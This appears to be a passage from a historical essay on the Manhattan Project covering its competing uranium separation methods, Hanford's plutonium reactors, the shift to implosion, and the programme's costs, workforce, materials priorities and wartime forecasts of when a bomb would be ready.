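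| November 1942 | The same committee | Electromagnetic plant and first reactor ahead of gaseous diffusion; no centrifuge |
| December 1942 | A review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT | Gaseous diffusion first; only a small electromagnetic plant |
| September 1943 | Groves | Electromagnetic plant doubled; gaseous diffusion reduced to a supporting role |
| Mid-1944 | Lawrence | Electromagnetic method the only way to a bomb by 1945 |
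| Early 1945 | The Army at Oak Ridge | Three methods working in series |

Gaseous diffusion was the first choice of both the MAUD Committee and Lewis. If Groves had backed only that method, he would have had no enriched uranium until March 1945.

### Building before the results were in

Trying several methods at once protected the programme against choosing the wrong one, but it did not make any of them faster. To save time on each, Groves overlapped research, design and construction. A chemical company would normally prove a process in the laboratory and then in a pilot plant before building a factory. On 12 November 1942 the Military Policy Committee took Groves and Conant's advice to skip the pilot stage for gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the plutonium reactors.

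Groves had already explained his reasoning to the Chicago scientists in October, when they were still comparing reactor designs. He gave them a week to decide and told them that even a wrong decision was better than none. Because time mattered more than money, he said, they should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

Lewis's committee thought that Lawrence could never produce enough uranium-235 to matter in the war. Conant disagreed, because a gaseous diffusion plant would yield no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running, while Lawrence's electromagnetic method might, if all went well, produce enough for a bomb in 1944. The two sides compromised on the size of the electromagnetic plant. On 28 December Roosevelt approved it, along with full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium. He also approved factories for heavy water, as a backup in case graphite proved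 a poor moderator.

Overlapping the stages was wasteful. Smyth wrote that designing the plutonium plant while research continued caused "a certain amount of confusion and inefficiency". Scientists had to study many alternative processes and investigate every possible cause of failure, even very unlikely ones. He thought a large share of their results from 1943 and 1944 would never be used for their original purpose.

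### The Chicago reactor

When Groves committed to plutonium, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Arthur Compton had brought the reactor research together in Chicago, where Fermi's team was stacking graphite and uranium in a racket court under the stands of a sports field. The pile, as they called it, contained 400 tons of graphite, 50 tons of uranium oxide and 6 tons of uranium metal. Compton had not told Groves that he was building it in the middle of a city. Groves found out in November, and he and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that it posed little danger.

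At 3:20 p.m. on 2 December 1942, the pile sustained the first artificial chain reaction. It ran at half a watt, and ten days later the team raised it to 200 watts. Crawford Greenewalt, an engineer from the chemical company DuPont, was among those watching the first run. The day before, Groves had told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant.

Groves committed the programme to a major plant before anyone knew that a reactor would work. Fermi's experiment on 2 December 1942 showed that a reactor could supply the neutrons to make plutonium in quantity. Groves later wrote that until then he had no experimental proof that uranium would turn into plutonium. He overstated the risk a little, because Seaborg's group had identified plutonium in early 1941, using a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator), and had isolated a microscopic sample of the pure element by August 1942.

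### The electromagnetic plant

Lawrence's machines at Berkeley, called calutrons, sent a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a vacuum tank, where a magnetic field steered the two isotopes into separate collectors. Each machine collected very little, and the designers of the Oak Ridge plant, code-named Y-12, calculated they would need 2,000 sources and collectors to obtain 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. They arranged the tanks and magnets in large ovals called racetracks.

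In January 1943 Groves shocked his contractors by telling them to have the first racetrack running by 1 July, although Lawrence was still changing the design of the tanks. Workers broke ground on 18 February, a month before the designers settled the plans, and draughtsmen soon could not produce blueprints fast enough. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnet coils.

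In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as previously estimated. Groves suspected that Los Alamos might later lower the figure, but Lawrence persuaded him to double the size of the plant.

Operators started the first racetrack that autumn and had trouble with almost every part of it. Tanks leaked, welds failed, and the magnets pulled the tanks out of line. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. On 15 December Groves shut the racetrack down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. Gosling blames the lack of a pilot plant, where many of these faults would probably have shown up.

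The second racetrack started in January 1944 and did little better. By the end of February it had produced about 200 grams of uranium containing 12 percent uranium-235. That amounted to 24 grams of the isotope, about a quarter of what the designers had hoped a full plant would produce each day. It was still enough to send samples to Los Alamos, more than a year before the gaseous diffusion plant produced anything. Lewis's committee had supported a small electromagnetic plant because it could provide such early samples.

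### The diffusion barrier

Gaseous diffusion relies on lighter molecules passing through a porous barrier more readily than heavier ones. The programme used uranium hexafluoride gas, in which molecules containing uranium-235 are less than 1 percent lighter than those containing uranium-238. Even a perfect barrier raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by only about 0.4 percent per pass. At that rate, doubling the ratio takes about 160 passes, so the plant needed a very large amount of barrier.

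The barrier needed millions of holes per square inch and had to withstand a highly corrosive gas. In November 1942 the committee seriously doubted that anyone could make enough barrier before the war ended. Builders nevertheless started on the main buildings of the plant, K-25, in September 1943. The buildings formed a U half a mile long. Nearby, the Army was building the world's largest steam-electric power station to run the plant.

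In late summer 1943 Groves dropped the most troublesome part of K-25, which would have carried out the final enrichment. K-25 would now enrich uranium to about 50 percent, and Y-12 would do the rest. At the start of 1944 there was still no good barrier, and Groves ordered a crash programme on the barrier alone. The only other option was to make so much barrier material that the small usable fraction would be enough. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it and were urging Groves to expand Y-12.

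The manufacturers eventually produced a working barrier. Engineers were testing K-25 for leaks, with its barriers installed, during the winter of 1944–45, and the plant began production on 12 March 1945. The barrier had held up this route for more than two years. This problem was purely one of engineering, since physicists had understood the principle before the war.

### Thermal diffusion and plants in series

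The plant that was quickest to build used thermal diffusion, a method the programme had already turned down. Philip Abelson, one of the discoverers of neptunium, was separating isotopes this way in tall columns of liquid between a hot wall and a cold one. The Uranium Committee had decided in 1940 that the method was not worth pursuing, and in 1942 Bush and Conant thought it would take too long. Abelson carried on with money from the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. Groves did not know how far Abelson had got until Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in late April 1944.

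Thermal diffusion could not make bomb material by itself, but Oppenheimer proposed feeding its slightly enriched uranium into the calutrons at Y-12. A calutron can process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in the feed from 0.7 to 1.4 percent roughly doubles the amount of the isotope it collects.

Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, on 21 June 1944 and gave the contractor 90 days to bring it into operation. It had 2,142 columns, compared with the 100 in Abelson's plant, and could use steam from the K-25 power station, which was almost finished. Some columns were producing slightly enriched uranium during the winter, and the plant was complete by March 1945. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran Oak Ridge for Groves, worked out a complicated schedule for passing material between the plants to maximize their combined output.

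Ord writes that the Americans realised "very late in the war" that each method worked best at a different level of enrichment. This is true of thermal diffusion, but Groves had decided in 1943 that K-25 would supply Y-12, because K-25 was in trouble. The arrangement therefore began more as a way to rescue the plant than as a discovery about efficiency.

Ord's diagram shows the methods of separation in parallel because any one of them would be enough. By 1945 they were working in series and depended on each other for speed, but a breakdown at K-25 or S-50 would only have slowed production, because Y-12 could still run on natural uranium.

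S-50 closed on 9 September 1945, a week after Japan formally surrendered, and the Army began shutting down Y-12 the same month. The Army kept the gaseous diffusion plant, which was cheaper to run. Y-12's electromagnetic method had been worth its cost mainly because it was available early.

### Plutonium at Hanford

The plutonium plant needed more space and electricity than Oak Ridge could provide, and an accident there could endanger nearby Knoxville. In January 1943 Groves chose a thinly populated site at Hanford, Washington, on the Columbia River. He had worked hard to recruit DuPont, whose engineers told him in late 1942 that they did not expect plutonium production to succeed in time. The introduction to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the company's agreement with the government, describes DuPont as extremely reluctant to take on such a speculative project. Because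 DuPont had been accused of profiteering in the First World War, it accepted a fee of one dollar and promised to leave the bomb business afterwards.

Each Hanford reactor contained 1,200 tons of graphite, three times as much as the Chicago pile, but engineers designed the first one to run at 250 megawatts, more than a million times the 200 watts that Fermi's team had reached. The main difficulty was removing the heat. Every pipe and coolant absorbs some neutrons, which lowers k, the number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. DuPont at first preferred helium as the coolant, since it absorbs almost none. Fermi then measured a higher k than anyone had expected, so the reactor could lose some neutrons to water and still sustain a chain reaction. In February 1943 Greenewalt reluctantly chose water, because he doubted that the helium compressors would be ready in time.

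The chemists had to scale up even more, expanding Seaborg's method for extracting plutonium about a billionfold. The used uranium was so radioactive that operators had to work by remote control from behind thick concrete. In May 1943 Greenewalt chose between two chemical processes, though even Seaborg saw little difference between them.

For plutonium, the programme did build a pilot plant, because DuPont insisted on one. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge began operating on 4 November 1943, more than two months after workers had broken ground for the first reactor at Hanford, so it came too late to guide the basic design. But the pilot chemical plant showed that the process Greenewalt had chosen worked poorly in one of the last stages, where the one he had rejected worked well. Hanford's engineers switched to the rejected process for that stage before finishing their own plant.

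The fuel slugs were a simpler part, but they almost stopped the reactors from starting. Each was a short piece of uranium sealed in an aluminium can to keep the water out. Many cans leaked because of faulty welds, and in the summer of 1944 Hanford still did not have enough good slugs to load a reactor.

### Reactor poisoning

Fermi put the first slug into the first Hanford reactor on 13 September 1944. Early on 27 September, operators ran it at a higher power than any previous reactor, though only at a fraction of its design capacity. After about three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reaction had stopped. The next morning the reaction started again, reached the same power and then faded as before.

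The cause was xenon-135, which absorbs slow neutrons more strongly than any other known nucleus. Its cross section is between two and three million barns, several thousand times that of uranium-235. Most of it forms when iodine-135, a product of fission, decays over several hours. As the reactor ran, xenon built up and absorbed neutrons until k fell below 1. After the reaction stopped, no new iodine formed, but the remaining iodine went on producing xenon for some hours. The xenon decayed with a half-life of about nine hours, and eventually too little was left to keep the reactor from starting again.

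The reactor could not tolerate a modest loss of neutrons. In early 1943, Greenewalt had worried that the design had a safety margin in k of only 1 percent. The problem had not appeared in the Chicago and Oak Ridge reactors, probably because they ran at much lower power and so produced much less xenon.

DuPont had given the reactor many more tubes for uranium than the scientists' design called for, and some of the scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. Filling the extra tubes raised k enough to overcome the xenon. Without them, the engineers would probably have had to build a larger reactor, because once a reactor had operated, radiation made many of its parts impossible to reach. The engineers had left this margin deliberately because they did not fully trust the calculations for a new kind of machine. Gosling calls the rescue fortuitous, and they were lucky that the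 margin was large enough.

Workers removed the first irradiated slugs on Christmas Day 1944, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945.

### Why the plutonium gun failed

When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, its scientists did not know whether plutonium released neutrons when it split. Without those neutrons, plutonium could not sustain a chain reaction and Hanford would be useless. According to Mark Chadwick, the scientists took apart four accelerators at universities, reassembled them at Los Alamos and invented ways to take measurements on the tiny samples they had. They soon established that plutonium did release neutrons.

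They planned to use the gun method for both materials. It fires one piece of fissile material into another, and the two together are large enough to sustain a chain reaction that neither could sustain alone. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before the pieces come together, the heat will melt them and the bomb will release very little energy.

Some stray neutrons come from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without absorbing a neutron. In December 1943 Emilio Segrè found that cosmic rays had caused some of the fissions in his uranium samples, so spontaneous fission was rarer than the scientists had expected. The pieces of uranium therefore did not have to come together as quickly, and the designers could use a smaller and lighter gun.

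Plutonium turned out to be worse because, in a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which undergoes spontaneous fission far more often. Seaborg had warned that this was likely. But the first plutonium had come from cyclotrons, which expose uranium to far fewer neutrons, so it contained very little plutonium-240. Los Alamos had no reactor-made plutonium to measure until the Oak Ridge pilot reactor began supplying it in the spring of 1944.

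These samples confirmed Seaborg's warning. The stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before any practical gun could bring the pieces together. Purifying the plutonium chemically would not help, because plutonium-240 is the same element as plutonium-239. Removing it would require isotope separation, which making plutonium was meant to avoid, and the two isotopes differ by only one unit of atomic weight, compared with three for uranium-235 and uranium-238.

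On 17 July 1944 Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun, which had passed its field tests in March. The first reactor at Hanford was almost complete, but its plutonium could contribute to the war only if Los Alamos could make implosion work.

### Reorganising around implosion

An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze plutonium from all sides. In denser metal, neutrons travel a shorter distance before they hit a nucleus, so fewer escape, and an amount that was too small to sustain a chain reaction becomes large enough. The compression is so fast that a stray neutron is much less likely to start the reaction early.

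The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea at Los Alamos since 1943, with little support and poor results. The laboratory took it more seriously late that year, after the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that a much faster implosion would squeeze the material more evenly and require less of it. Oppenheimer put George Kistiakowsky, an expert on explosives, in charge of perfecting the technique. So Los Alamos, too, was already working on a second method when the first one failed, though it had assigned far fewer people to the second.

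Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks of abandoning the plutonium gun. Robert Bacher led a new division to experiment with implosion and design the bomb, and Kistiakowsky led another to develop the explosives. Conant moved scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos and hired every civilian machinist he could find, and the Army added technically trained soldiers. A rocket research team at the California Institute of Technology helped with components and supplies.

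The staff had little earlier work to build on. Gillier and Lenfle's *Experimenting in the Unknown* identifies three main difficulties in the implosion experiments of 1943–1945: a lack of theory, inadequate scientific instruments and no existing organisation for such work. An implosion takes a tiny fraction of a second and destroys the device, so the experimenters had to develop ways to observe implosions while still learning to produce them.

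Gosling judges that the programme's success went from doubtful to probable between July 1944 and April 1945. Los Alamos settled the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945 and approved a design for the implosion device in March.

### What remained unknown after 1942

By January 1943 the US programme had a working reactor, presidential approval and enough money. The table sorts the main remaining obstacles by type and includes the first chain reaction for comparison. A discovery is a fact about nature that nobody had established. A measurement is the value of a quantity that physicists already knew mattered. An engineering obstacle is a device or process that did not yet work, and construction means building the plants.

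| Type | Obstacle | When people worked on it or settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether a chain reaction could sustain itself | 2 December 1942 |
| Discovery | Whether plutonium releases neutrons when it splits | 1943 |
| Discovery | Spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium | Spring to July 1944 |
| Discovery | Xenon poisoning | September 1944; overcome by December |
| Measurement | The value of k in a large reactor | Early 1943 |
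| Measurement | Cross sections and neutrons per fission | 1943–1945 |
| Measurement | Critical masses, tested with real metal | Late 1944 to mid-1945 |
| Engineering | Reliable electromagnetic racetracks | Autumn 1943 to winter 1944–45 |
| Engineering | Barrier for gaseous diffusion | 1942 to winter 1944–45 |
| Engineering | Plutonium extraction on a large scale | August 1942 to January 1945 |
| Engineering | Implosion | 1943 to July 1945 |
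| Construction | Y-12, first four racetracks | February 1943 to April 1944 |
| Construction | K-25 | September 1943 to March 1945 |
| Construction | Hanford, first reactor and first chemical plant | August 1943 to December 1944 |
| Construction | S-50 | June 1944 to March 1945 |

Two of these discoveries, the spontaneous fission and the xenon, came after the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and either could have ruined the plutonium route. Scientists identified each far sooner than they had identified fission, which the best laboratories in Europe had missed for four years. One reason is that the programme was testing for such failures. Fermi's group had no reason in 1934 to think anything was wrong, whereas the staff at Hanford could not overlook a reactor that had stopped.

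The engineering obstacles lasted longest, and construction went on while people worked on them. Workers spent more than a year building K-25 before there was a satisfactory barrier to install in it. The four building jobs in the table add up to about 57 months, but together they took only 25 because they overlapped. The overlap did not necessarily save 32 months, because a programme that knew one method would work could have built fewer plants, although nobody in 1943 could have said which ones to leave out.

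### Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Los Alamos decided to test the plutonium bomb before using it, but not the uranium bomb. The uranium bomb's gun was adapted from ordinary artillery, and field trials in late 1944 had removed most of the doubts about it. There was also little uranium-235 to spare. In August 1944 Groves had expected enough for one bomb by August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. The plutonium bomb relied on implosion, which was new, and laboratory experiments could not show whether all the parts would work together. Hanford's reactors could also replace the plutonium used in a test.

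The planners took the possibility of failure seriously enough to order a steel container weighing more than 200 tons. They could set off the device inside it and recover the plutonium if the device did not explode properly. They had the container hauled to the desert but left it out of the final plans.

The Trinity test, planned for 4 July 1945, took place at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July. Gosling gives its energy as equivalent to 18,600 tons of TNT. In the autumn of 1944 the theorists had expected about 1,000 tons from the first weapon, and by April 1945 they had raised their estimate to about 5,000. Groves recalled that even after Trinity nobody could be sure uranium-235 would behave as plutonium had, though they knew of no reason to expect it to be very different.

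On 6 August the United States dropped the untested uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It exploded with the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT and killed 70,000 people immediately. Radiation sickness and injuries had doubled the death toll by the end of the year. On 9 August a plutonium bomb like the Trinity device destroyed much of Nagasaki and killed tens of thousands more. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

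| Completion | Date | Time since the Chicago reactor |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear explosion (plutonium) | 16 July 1945 | 2 years 7 months |
| First use of a uranium bomb | 6 August 1945 | 2 years 8 months |
| First use of a plutonium bomb | 9 August 1945 | 2 years 8 months |

The Trinity test came 364 days after Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun. Ord finds it striking that the United States finished two such different bombs within three days of each other. He attributes this to strict timetables and a willingness to spend whatever was needed to meet them. That is probably right, though the two bombs were delayed for different reasons. The uranium bomb's design was ready in February 1945, but Oak Ridge took until the summer to produce enough uranium-235. Hanford's plutonium began to arrive that February, while Los Alamos was still working on a bomb that could use it.

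## The Manhattan Project in dollars, workers and national output

By the end of August 1945, the month in which the United States dropped both bombs, the US programme had spent about $1.75 billion. Histories more often give $2 billion or $2.2 billion, mainly because they stop counting later. The official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published the spending month by month, and Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, copied their table into the comments on a post by Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Adding up the months gives these totals:

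| Up to the end of | Total spent |
|---|---|
| August 1942 | $15 million |
| December 1943 | $361 million |
| December 1944 | $1.30 billion |
| August 1945 | $1.75 billion |
| December 1945 | $1.91 billion |
| December 1946 | $2.19 billion |

More than half of the money the project had spent by August 1945 was spent in 1944. Total spending did not pass $2 billion until May 1946. Gosling gives $2.2 billion as the cost by the end of the war, but the monthly figures do not add up to that until the end of 1946.

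The August 1945 total includes research from before the Army took over. It leaves out Project Silverplate, in which the Army Air Forces modified 46 B-29 bombers, trained the unit that flew them and supported its base in the Pacific. The research institute Brookings puts the cost of Silverplate at $76 million in 1996 dollars. Ord gets $1.83 billion by adding this $76 million to a total in 1940s dollars. Brookings multiplies 1944 dollars by about 11.4 to convert them to 1996 dollars, so Silverplate cost about $7 million at the time. Including it brings the total to $1.76 billion.

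### Where the money went

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the spending to the end of 1945. Hewlett and Anderson divide spending into "plant" and "operations".

| Site or expense | Cost | Share of total | Plant, as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
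| – Headquarters and utilities | $156 million | 8% | 65% |
| – Clinton Laboratories, pilot reactor | $27 million | 1% | 44% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | $16 million | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford, plutonium | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
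| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | 1% | 59% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

This total is $21 million less than the total from the monthly figures for the same date, a difference of about 1 percent that Wellerstein does not explain. Ord's shares for Oak Ridge and Hanford are slightly lower, at 60 percent and 20 percent, because he counts Silverplate as 4 percent of the whole when it was less than half a percent.

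Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, and Los Alamos, the most famous site, accounted for 4 percent. Wellerstein concludes that building the bomb was arguably more a matter of industrial production than of scientific research. He quotes Oppenheimer telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

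The share spent on construction is less certain than the table suggests. Ord puts it at about two-thirds, while the table shows 73 percent for plant, a term Hewlett and Anderson did not define. Wellerstein guesses that plant covers construction and large one-off purchases, with wages and electricity under operations. But Hewlett and Anderson counted 91 percent of research and development as plant, so the category probably includes more than buildings and machinery. Excluding research and development lowers plant to 70 percent of the total. Construction probably took between two-thirds and three-quarters.

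Brookings divides the cost to August 1945 by the four bombs built by then, one of them unused, and gets $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars, or about $440 million at the time. This average is a poor guide to the cost of making another bomb, since most of the money had gone into plants that could keep producing material. According to Wellerstein, nobody kept track of the cost of each additional bomb.

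### The share of national output

The gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, the value of everything its economy produced, was about $225 billion in 1944. The programme's share was:

- In the peak year, 1944: $0.939 billion ÷ $225 billion = 0.42 percent
- From the start to August 1945: $1.755 billion ÷ $225 billion = 0.78 percent of one year's GDP

Ord puts the programme's peak spending at about "a two-thousandth of GDP" (0.05 percent) in one place and at 0.4 percent in another. The second figure is right. It also appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, although a note there wrongly gives 1946 as the peak year.

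The smaller figure probably comes from dividing one month's spending by a year's GDP. In August 1944, the most expensive month, the programme spent $111 million, which is almost exactly 0.05 percent of the year's GDP of $225 billion. The same spending is 0.6 percent of a month's GDP, about $19 billion.

These shares are far too small to support what Bohr reportedly told Teller when he saw Los Alamos, that the Americans had turned the whole country into a factory, just as he had warned. The programme's share of electricity was larger, but not enormous. Wellerstein, citing records found by Cameron Reed, put Oak Ridge's use at about 0.9 percent of all the electricity generated in the United States. He was replying to a reader of his post who had quoted a claim of one-seventh.

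### Compared with the rest of the war

Ord puts total American spending on the war at $296 billion. Spread evenly over 1942 to 1945, that is about $203 million a day, so the bomb cost just under nine days of war. Several ordinary categories of equipment cost more:

| Wartime spending | Cost | Multiple of the bomb programme |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | $5.7 billion | 3.2 |
| Clothing | $5.3 billion | 3.0 |
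| Artillery | $3.3 billion | 1.9 |
| Conventional bombs, mines and grenades | $2.8 billion | 1.6 |
| B-29 bombers, production only | $2.5 billion | 1.4 |
| Ammunition for small arms | $2.4 billion | 1.4 |
| Small arms | $2.2 billion | 1.3 |

The B-29 figure is the roughest. Wellerstein multiplied 3,970 aircraft by a unit cost of about $640,000 from Wikipedia, and the total excludes development costs. Even so, the United States seems to have spent more on the bomber than on the atomic bomb.

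### What it would cost today

Ord converts his total of $1.83 billion into about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, multiplying by 16.4. At the same rate, $1.75 billion becomes $29 billion. But US GDP in 2016 was about $18.8 trillion, and 0.78 percent of that is $147 billion, about five times as much.

The two answers differ because the economy grew as well as prices. By Ord's measure, prices rose about 16-fold between 1944 and 2016, while GDP in current dollars rose about 84-fold, so the country was producing about five times as much. The price-adjusted figure estimates what it would cost to buy the same labour, concrete and machinery again. The GDP figure estimates the size of a programme that would take the same share of the nation's resources. Anyone comparing AI spending with the Manhattan Project has to choose between these measures. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the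 American one in 2025, the same share would be about $235 billion for the whole programme and $125 billion for the peak year.

Price adjustments are also inconsistent. Brookings multiplies by 11.4 to reach 1996 dollars, while the Congressional Research Service multiplies by only 10 to reach 2008 dollars, although prices rose between those years. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, prefers an economy-wide price index to a consumer price index, because the project was a large capital investment and atomic bombs "are not really consumer goods".

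The Manhattan Project's size relative to the Apollo Moon programme depends on the measure. Apollo cost $98 billion and the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion through 1946, both in 2008 dollars. Yet each took 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, because the economy was much larger in the 1960s and Apollo's spending was spread over 14 years instead of five.

### Half a million workers

The project's own workforce records are in the *Manhattan District History*, thirty-six volumes that the Department of Energy has put online. In June 1944, 22 months after the Army created the Manhattan District, contractors employed 125,310 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. The figure excludes military personnel, among them more than 3,600 soldiers with scientific or technical skills by August 1945.

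According to the Manhattan District's volume on personnel, construction employment peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944 and fell to about 47,000 by the end of that year. Employment in operations and research did not peak until May 1945, when it reached 68,928.

Many more people worked on the project than the peak suggests, because turnover was high. In an average month, 20 percent of the construction workers at Hanford left. At that rate, an employer has to hire 2,400 people a year to keep 1,000 jobs filled. The monthly rate at Oak Ridge was 17 percent for construction workers and 6.6 percent for workers operating the plants. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of those came before the war ended. The number of individuals may be somewhat lower, since some people could have been hired twice. Ord calculates that the work totaled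 about 220,000 person-years, so the average stay was only about five and a half months.

Pay may have mattered more to the construction workers who resigned from Hanford than they said. Illness was the most common reason they gave, and only 2 percent complained about wages. But when DuPont cut the working week there from 58 hours to 48 in August 1943, turnover rose sharply among electricians and other skilled workers. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, which reduced turnover and helped recruitment. The District's historians concluded that more take-home pay often worked better than trying to persuade people to stay.

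These counts leave out people who worked for suppliers. One reader of Wellerstein's post suggested that including them and other support workers would bring the total to a tenth of the American workforce. That is hard to reconcile with the project's spending, which already includes payments to suppliers and came to less than half a percent of national output.

### How many scientists?

Nobody counted the project's scientists carefully. Ord gives a range of 6,000 to 10,000 nationwide, which he got from a staff member at the Atomic Heritage Foundation, which preserved the project's history. That would be only 1 or 2 percent of everyone who worked on it.

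The same estimate places a third to a half of the scientists at Los Alamos, or between 2,000 and 5,000 people. But Wellerstein reads the employment graph as showing at most a couple of thousand contractor employees, in all occupations, at Los Alamos and its associated sites. The upper end of the range is plausible only if it includes many technically trained soldiers, or people who were there at different times. Its plausibility also depends on whether technicians and engineers count as scientists.

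Los Alamos and the separate budget for research and development made up about 8 percent of the cost, much less than the factories. But Ord argues that this understates how hard the scientific work was, because there were few suitable scientists and other war projects, such as radar, needed them too. The United States had a large network of well-funded universities and many Jewish scientists who had fled Hitler. No country could have added many more elite scientists in the six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

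The District's records support this. They describe chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians as no easier to find than the much larger numbers of workers with common skills. Scientists often asked for higher salaries than officials thought justified, and the District paid because the project could not succeed without them. Money could therefore attract scientists to the project, but mostly by taking them from other work. The District also had to request draft deferments for young scientists.

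### Priorities and materials

Money was easier to get. In February 1944 congressional leaders, who knew almost nothing about the project, gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". But in a wartime economy, money did not guarantee that a factory would fill an order, because the government gave each military programme a priority rating and manufacturers had to schedule their work accordingly.

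The Manhattan District (1947) records that the project began in July 1942 with a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction, partly to avoid attracting attention. It did not receive AA-1 until July 1944, though Ord dates this to September 1942. In September 1942 Groves instead obtained the power to give individual orders the highest rating, AAA, when he could not otherwise get the goods in time. He needed it by early 1943, when the project wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric. Because 80 percent of the company's orders were already rated AA-1, an AA-3 order would have had to wait.

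Some materials were so scarce that even a high priority rating was not a good way to get them. Y-12's magnets, for example, used silver from the Treasury in place of copper, which the Army needed for artillery shells. The silver was a loan, so its value does not appear in the project's costs.

Skilled tradesmen were also scarce. When ordinary recruiting did not find 2,500 more electricians for Hanford and Oak Ridge, the government and the electricians' union arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time. In late 1944 the District needed 190 machinists and toolmakers for Los Alamos and sent out recruiting teams that could take men from other urgent war work over their employers' objections.

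Machine tools were no easier to get. In early 1944 Los Alamos needed 70 of them, and manufacturers were quoting four to six months for delivery. The District learned that an aircraft factory on Long Island was losing its contracts, stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the tools Los Alamos needed, and got all 70. Over the whole project, the District acquired about 4,000 used machine tools and 5,000 new ones.

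The Manhattan Project cost about 0.6 percent of what the country spent on the war, but it accounted for a much larger share of the orders rated AAA, which took priority over all others. From October 1944 to February 1945, the Manhattan District placed $9 million of the $22 million in AAA orders, or 41 percent.

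## Wartime forecasts of when the bomb would be ready

Long before anyone knew how to make an atomic bomb, the leaders of the US programme had to forecast when one would be ready, because a bomb that arrived after the war would not have justified the money and scarce materials. Most of the dates they gave in 1941 and 1942 were six months to two years too early. By late 1944, Groves had a date for the uranium bomb that was correct to within a week.

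The table lists the main forecasts. Some predict when there would be enough fissile material and others when there would be a usable bomb. These are different events, because a programme could have enough plutonium but no working design. For "any bomb", the error is the time between the predicted date and the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. For the uranium bomb, it is the time between the predicted date and the bomb's use on 6 August.

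| Forecast made | By | What they had to go on | Event | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Compton's Academy committee | Research on slow neutrons | Any bomb | Hardly before 1945 | None |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Laboratory work on diffusion; engineers' advice | Material for a uranium bomb | End of 1943 | About 18 months early |
| January 1942 | Uranium section in Washington | Very incomplete data | Results from each method | Not given by Smyth | – |
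| March 1942 | Bush | Methods approaching pilot plants | Completion of the project | 1944 | 7–19 months early |
| June 1942 | Bush and Conant | Four methods that looked feasible | Any bomb | Early 1944 | About 17 months early |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | The first reactor; a review by engineers | Production of one bomb a month | Around the start of 1945 | About 6 months early |
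| June 1943 | Bush | Electromagnetic plant under construction | Any bomb | Early January 1945 | 6 months early |
| August 1943 | Military Policy Committee | The same, with the first racetrack nearly ready | Any bomb | Autumn 1944 or 1 January 1945 | 6–10 months early |
| August 1944 | Groves | Enriched uranium from a working plant | Material for a uranium bomb | By August 1945 | None |
| By late 1944 | Groves | The same, plus trials of the gun | Uranium bomb | 1 August 1945 | 5 days early |
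| April 1945 | Groves | An approved implosion design; plutonium arriving | Implosion test | Early July 1945 | 1–2 weeks early |
| April 1945 | Groves | The same | Implosion bomb for use | Late August 1945 | 1–3 weeks late |

### The forecasts of 1941 and 1942

The MAUD Committee got its date from its engineering advisers and assumed that no major and entirely unforeseen difficulty would arise. It allowed one or two months to work out how to fire the two pieces of uranium together. It expected to do this while the plant was producing the material, so it added no time for the weapon itself.

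The end of 1943 is the better date to test, because it is the date the committee gave for the material. Gosling reports the forecast as a bomb in about two years, but two years from July 1941 is July 1943, before the material was due. The committee mentioned two years only in explaining that planning for a factory had to start at once if the weapon was to be ready by then.

That forecast was for two and a half years of work after a prompt start, but Roosevelt did not approve a full-scale gaseous diffusion plant until 28 December 1942. Two and a half years from then is the end of June 1945, within weeks of when Oak Ridge had enough uranium-235. This comparison overstates the engineers' accuracy, because research had continued in the meantime and the diffusion plant they had in mind could not have produced the material on its own by that date. Still, a good part of their 18-month error came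 from the late start.

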